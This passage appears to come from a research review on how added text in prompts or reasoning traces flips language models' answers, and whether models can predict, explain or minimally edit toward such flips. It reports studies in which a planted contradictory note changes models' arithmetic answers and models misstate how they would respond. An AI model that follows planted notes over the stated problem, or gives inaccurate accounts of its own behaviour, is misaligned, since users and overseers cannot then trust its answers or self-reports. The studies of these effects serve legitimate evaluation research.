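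Without the answer line, errors in the middle third caused a loss of 6.3 points, slightly more than errors at the end. With the line in place, errors in the middle third caused no loss. An experimenter who used only the original solutions would have concluded that the last steps of reasoning mattered most.

A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each condition for the same model.

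| Reasoning | Correct answer line: accuracy (%) | Wrong answer line: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong | 95 | 2 |

Accuracy fell by 60 points when correct reasoning ended in a wrong last line, but by only 5 when wrong reasoning ended in a correct one. The model could work from the reasoning when it had to, as it scored 96 per cent without an answer line. Relying on the last line is not entirely unreasonable, since a prompt that contains a finished solution may look like a request to report its result.

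Larger models copied the wrong answer less often. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5-7B gave that answer every time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) in 30 per cent of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1 per cent. These problems were easy, however, and in the experiment with edited drafts from another agent, even DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model, followed a changed conclusion over correct reasoning on about a quarter of the harder questions.

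Garcia proposes three checks for studies that put errors into traces:

- Test the model on the question alone, to confirm that it needs the trace.
- Record where the trace states the final answer.
- Introduce errors at the beginning, middle and end separately.

These checks would reveal the danger, but measuring it requires the matched comparison, in which the experimenter repeats the test without the answer line. Garcia also recommends this comparison.

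The same problem can affect forced answers. Once a trace contains "so the answer is C", a model made to answer immediately may repeat C even if it was about to check C and reject it. Some of the 760 tokens that Datta and colleagues count after the last change may therefore be genuine checking. In *Contextual Drag*, the wrong drafts include their final answers, and in the Game of 24 the answer is the expression whose structure the researchers compare. Removing the final answers would show how much of the drafts' influence comes from their reasoning.

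### From the moment of change to its cause

Even measuring the potential perfectly at every sentence would not show what an addition did. Suppose a model is about to write either sentence A, after which it answers correctly 85 per cent of the time, or sentence B, after which it does so 10 per cent of the time. With nothing added, it writes A in 80 per cent of runs, and its accuracy is 70 per cent (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10). Adding an irrelevant paragraph cuts A to 40 per cent of runs, and accuracy falls to 40 per cent.

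The potential drops at B in every run that goes through it, and B is just as harmful without the paragraph as with it. The drop correctly marks where the run went wrong, but the paragraph caused the extra errors by making B more common, and you can't see this from a single trace. A forced answer is even less informative, because it may not change until several sentences after B, when the model first states a result.

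Finding the cause requires keeping the trace up to that point fixed and changing only the addition. Rodionov and colleagues did this in their 64-token test, which is good evidence that irrelevant context directly makes a model more likely to stop checking. Garcia instead kept the question fixed and changed one line of the trace, which shows that this line determined many of the answers. Neither experiment explains what happens inside the network. The text of a trace cannot settle that either, since the model's trace described the Shakespeare passage as irrelevant and its reasoning still changed.

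A full test would combine the two by cutting traces written with and without an addition at the same stage, then finishing each one both with and without the addition. If removing the addition restores the correct answer, it was still affecting the model at that stage. If the wrong answer persists, the addition's effect is already in the written reasoning. The "Wait" experiment covers half of this design, because it used only traces written with Shakespeare. None of these studies applies the full design to a short background detail that flips a confident correct answer. For such flips, forced answers and resampling can show where in the trace the answer changes, but not whether the detail acted there or many sentences earlier.

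## Whether models can predict what will change their answers

Following an answer through a trace by resampling can take hundreds of runs, and a search for text that flips an answer can take dozens per question. Asking the model what would change its answer would take far fewer. If a model could reliably predict that a sentence would change its answer, a user could remove the sentence or check the answer before relying on it.

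Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested whether models can predict what will change their answers. In one problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the question is their combined weight. Alex weighs 498 pounds, so the answer is 623. The researchers added "(In this dataset, Alex's recorded weight is 497 lb.)" and ran the altered problem ten times on each of three models. GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3. In a separate conversation, each model was shown both versions and predicted that its final answer would be the same for both.

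The flips are partly defensible, because the note contradicts the problem and a reader could take it as a correction. In the published transcripts, GPT-5.5 and Gemini identified the contradiction and followed the note as a correction. But when asked to predict their answers, both predicted that they would ignore the note and use the relationship stated in the problem. The prediction prompt may have contributed to these wrong predictions, since it showed the two versions side by side and described the note as "extra content", which makes it look less like part of the problem.

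Models can also overestimate how much part of a prompt affects their answer. One prompt asked how many hours a 360-piece puzzle would take and told the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored that instruction in all five runs and gave the correct answer, 1 hour. Yet it predicted that, of three parts of the prompt, removing this instruction would change its answer the most. Removing it changed nothing, but removing the request for hours changed the answer every time, usually to 60.

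### Majority labels and a fair baseline

To mark a prediction, the researchers run the model several times on each version of the prompt and compare the most frequent answer to each. The correct prediction is "yes" if these answers differ and "no" if they match. Claude's "no" on the weight problem counts as right because 7 of its 10 answers stayed at 623. But a user who sent the altered problem once would have had roughly a 30 per cent chance of getting 622. In a separate task, models estimate the probability of a flip, which captures such cases better.

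For their main comparison of 18 models, Zeng and colleagues ran each prompt only once to limit the cost. Some of the reasoning models cannot run at temperature zero, so their two answers can differ by chance. When that happens, a model that sensibly predicted no change is marked wrong. Taking more samples hardly changed the overall score of Llama 3.1 8B, but that model does not reason before answering, so the result is little evidence about the models with the noisiest labels.

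Raw accuracy would also flatter a model that rarely changes its answers. If additions flip only 5 per cent of a model's answers, it can score 95 per cent by always predicting "no flip", without knowing anything about particular cases. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that always gives the commonest outcome:

skill = score of the model's predictions − score of the rule

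Skill is a predictor's accuracy minus the accuracy of always predicting "no flip", so that rule has a skill of zero. If a model's answers flip half the time, the rule is 50 per cent accurate, and a predictor with 95 per cent accuracy would have a skill of 0.45.

This correction is harsh when flips are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 answers flip, and a model predicts a flip for 4 of those and for 6 of the other 95. It makes seven mistakes, so its accuracy is 93 per cent and its skill is −0.02. Yet it predicted 80 per cent of the flips and raised a false alarm on only 6 per cent of the other answers, which would be very useful to someone deciding which answers to check. A model can therefore have real self-knowledge and still score zero or below on the flip question. Even perfect predictions would score only 0.05 in this case, and this limit may partly explain why some smaller models outscored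 several stronger ones on this question.

The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147 over nine tasks. Two of those tasks, predicting one's own full output and writing an edit that flips the answer, have no simple rule to compare against, so their raw scores count in full and can dominate the average. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B had an average skill of 0.108 over all nine tasks, but −0.013 over the seven tasks that have such a rule, slightly worse than the rule itself.

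### What training improved

Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models to predict their own behaviour. A second model proposed edits to questions from about 100 datasets. The model being trained answered each question with and without the edit, and these answers determined the correct prediction. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct predictions, with a bonus for replies in the required format. The table compares each model before and after training on all the tasks together.

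| Model | Average skill, before | Average skill, after | Skill on the flip question, before | Skill on the flip question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | −0.107 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | −0.068 | −0.089 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | 0.082 | −0.027 |

Training raised average skill in all three models, but two of them got worse at predicting whether an addition would flip the answer, and none beat the rule on that question. Training on that question alone worked slightly better. GPT-OSS-20B then scored 0.013, and the other two scored below zero.

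Some of the average gain also came from models giving more replies that the scoring program could read. An unreadable reply gets the worst possible score, so a model's raw score is the share of readable replies multiplied by their quality. If the readable share rises from 80 to 100 per cent and quality stays at 0.7, the score rises from 0.56 to 0.70 although the predictions are no better. The researchers calculate that better predictions account for 88 per cent of the raw gain in Qwen3-8B, 45 per cent in Llama and 38 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B, though Qwen3-8B had the smallest gain of the three.

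### Knowledge of oneself or of models in general

Even if a model does get better at predicting its own flips, it might be relying on general knowledge of how language models behave, which an outsider could also have, rather than on introspection. The usual test, which Binder and colleagues introduced in 2024, is to train a second model on the same data about the first. If the first model has information about itself that an outsider lacks, known as privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second model does.

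Zeng and colleagues found that models were not consistently better than other models at predicting their own behaviour. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, with a skill of 0.129 against 0.067 on Qwen3-8B's behaviour and 0.125 against 0.085 on GPT-OSS-20B's. The researchers therefore do not read the gains from training as consistent evidence of introspection. The comparison is hard to interpret in either direction, because a generally stronger model can predict a weaker one's behaviour better even if the weaker one has some private information.

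*Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a similar test with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, training each on claims about itself and on claims about the other. Training helped on new cases, but the model trained on the other's data did just as well. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped predict that behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the model seeing its own reasoning trace, though the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not produce one. The studies measure different things, since an explanation can contain useful information that a yes-or-no forecast leaves out.

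Even if models had an advantage in predicting their own behavior, the mechanism would remain unclear. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some researchers attribute the advantage to similarity, because models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that a trained model may retrieve a stored fact about its preferences without monitoring the process that produces a decision.

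### Edits that work and edits that are minimal

A more demanding test is to ask the model what change would flip its answer. For example, a clinician might ask what would have to be different about a case for the model to predict a low risk of heart disease. The model should describe an edit that makes it give the other answer when it sees the edited case in a new conversation. The edit should also be the smallest one that works, because a large edit reveals little about what the decision depends on.

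These two aims conflict when a model does not know where its answer changes. Suppose a model predicts a price above $1.5 million for a house only if the floor area is at least 4,000 square feet, and the house has 2,000. Proposing 10,000 square feet would change the prediction but reveal little about the threshold, while 3,000 would be a smaller change but would leave the prediction below $1.5 million. The model can meet both aims by proposing 4,000, but only if it knows the threshold.

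Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured both aims exactly. They built three small datasets in which a model had to predict income, house prices or heart disease from two to four features. Each dataset contained every combination of the permitted values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers recorded each model's prediction for every case, so they could look up the nearest case with the other prediction. This is one of the few settings where researchers can find the true smallest edit, in the stronger sense of "smallest", rather than only an upper bound on its size.

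They scored each edit that worked by its excess distance:

excess distance = distance to the edited case − distance to the nearest case that flips the prediction

The distance is the average change over the four features, with each change expressed as a fraction of that feature's range. Areas range from 500 to 10,000 square feet. In the example above, changing the area to 4,000 square feet gives a distance of 0.05, and changing it to 10,000 gives 0.21, so the larger proposal has an excess of 0.16.

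When asked only for an edit that would flip the prediction, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but its edits had average excess distances of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 on the three datasets. To push a house price above $1.5 million, it set every feature to its maximum in 46 per cent of cases. When the seven models were asked for the smallest edit, their average success rate on the income data fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Over all three datasets, the models found an exact smallest edit in 15 per cent of cases, up from 3 per cent without that request, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any dataset.

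The small edits that worked were very close to minimal, with excess distances of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because the measure excludes failed edits. A model that always made one tiny change would fail in most cases and succeed only in those already next to the threshold, where its excess distance would be close to zero.

Mayne and colleagues tested other explanations for the failed edits. For Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, 91.4 per cent of the failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so unstable predictions were not the cause. o3 picked the nearest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials, so difficulty with the distance measure was not the cause either. In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek-R1 model, they found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer to the edited case. Telling that model to make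 such predictions raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

Repeated testing can partly replace a model's ability to predict what will change its answers. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model revise its edits using feedback such as the confidence of the model whose prediction the edits are meant to change. The resulting edits balanced changing the prediction with staying small better than those from three existing methods.

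### Larger models and longer texts

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that larger models succeeded much more often. Ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters edited film reviews, or passages that might support a given statement, to change their own classification of the text. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4 per cent of the time on average, and the largest 89 per cent.

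The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In one illustration, the model edits a review so that a "dull, predictable" film becomes an "engaging, enjoyable" one. Any capable writer could make that edit, and almost any classifier would then call the review positive. The model doesn't need to know its own threshold to do this, but it would to find the exact area at which its price prediction changes. Much of the improvement in larger models may therefore come from better writing and classification. Having a different model write the edits would show how much self-knowledge contributes.

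There is no reference answer for the smallest edit that would change a film review's classification, so Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained after the model edited it. They also compared the edited words with the words people had marked as evidence for the classification. The edits were usually smaller and overlapped more with the human choices when the model was asked to list the important words first and then change only some of them.

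The researchers conclude that this method lowers the success rate, but their results support that against only one of the two alternatives. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and task, 63 per cent of the edits worked, compared with 62 per cent for a plain request and 65 per cent when the request followed the original classification in the same conversation. The method therefore made edits look more like human explanations, with little change in how often they worked.

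### Words whose influence models deny

Words that nobody would think to mention can also influence a model. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted single words from a model's context and checked whether its most probable next word changed. In one case, deleting "and" from 17 words earlier changed the next word from "complete" to "significant", yet the model predicted that the deletion would make no difference. The two words had close probabilities before the deletion, 14.4 and 12.1 per cent, so a small shift was enough to reverse their order.

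Depending on the model and dataset, the Qwen models denied the influence of 31 to 80 per cent of the words whose deletion changed the next word, and the Gemma models denied the influence of 11 to 46 per cent. But the researchers report verdicts only on words that had an effect. A model that always answered "no change" would have a denial rate of 100 per cent, even though it would be right about most words in a text. The researchers would also need verdicts on words without an effect to distinguish ignorance from a habit of answering "no", the problem that the skill score addresses.

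A change in the next word often leaves the final answer alone, so Jiang and colleagues also measured how each word of the prompt affected the whole reply. They picked the most influential word that the model judged irrelevant, suppressed it by setting the model's stored representation of it to zero, and had the model answer again. On school arithmetic problems, this changed 23.0 per cent of Qwen3.5-4B's final answers, counting only questions on which they suppressed a word:

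| Change after suppressing one word | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 13.5 |
| Right to wrong | 4.6 |
| One wrong answer to another | 4.9 |

Accuracy over all questions rose from 72.3 to 81.2 per cent. If accuracy was also about 72 per cent on the questions in the table, the harmful flip rate was roughly 6 per cent and the corrective flip rate was nearly 50 per cent. The average gain over five datasets was 3.9 points for Qwen3.5-4B and between 1.1 and 1.5 points for each of the other three models.

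Jiang and colleagues attribute the gains to removing distracting words, but the models may instead have gained accuracy by reasoning at greater length. The words suppressed most often came from the instructions, including "sentences", "then" and "final", and for one model "concise". Suppressing such words could have weakened a request to be brief. Comparing reply lengths, or suppressing words only within the problem, would test this explanation.

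Qwen3.5-4B's verdicts helped in choosing which word to suppress. When the researchers suppressed the most influential word regardless of the verdict, the model's accuracy fell to 44.2 per cent, probably because that word was often a number the problem needed. However, the prompt for these verdicts stated that numbers almost always matter and that common words such as "the" and "and" almost never do. GPT-5.6 and a Gemini model also chose slightly better words for Qwen3.5-4B than it chose for itself, raising its accuracy to 82.7 and 83.0 per cent, so a general sense of which words matter in a problem was evidently enough to choose well.

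### Stated reasons across a flip

Even if a model cannot predict a flip, its explanation afterwards might show what changed. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the written reasoning behind opposite answers to the same factual question. Eight models each saw a document with a false answer. One version of the prompt presented the document as a source that contradicted the model's earlier answer. Another told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

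In 71 cases, a model accepted the false answer under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and measured how similar in meaning the two pieces of reasoning were, using a scale on which 1 means their numerical representations point in the same direction. Similarity averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions.

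One question was about Tsutomu Seki's occupation, and the document called him a politician. Under two different prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described him as a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and also taught or played the guitar. It rejected the document's answer under one prompt but accepted it under the other, adding that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician.

The similarity is high partly because two texts about the same astronomer will share most of their content, even if one decisive sentence differs. Here, the sentence about a second Tsutomu Seki does explain why Claude accepted the false answer. The result is better evidence that most of the written reasoning is background that stays the same whichever answer the model gives than that the model gave no reason for changing its answer.

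GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning under the two prompts was reliably less similar when its answer flipped. In the five pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, its reasoning contained specific facts under one prompt and a statement that it did not know under the other. But the comparison included only 12 flips from GPT-4o and at most 13 from any other model, so it could easily have missed real differences in the other models.

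A model's stated confidence carried some information that its arguments did not. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 after reasoning and before answering. On questions about obscure people and works, each extra point was associated with about 38 per cent lower odds of accepting the document's answer. Confidence was also higher when the model had known the fact before seeing the document, but the correlation was only 0.13, so prior knowledge accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings.
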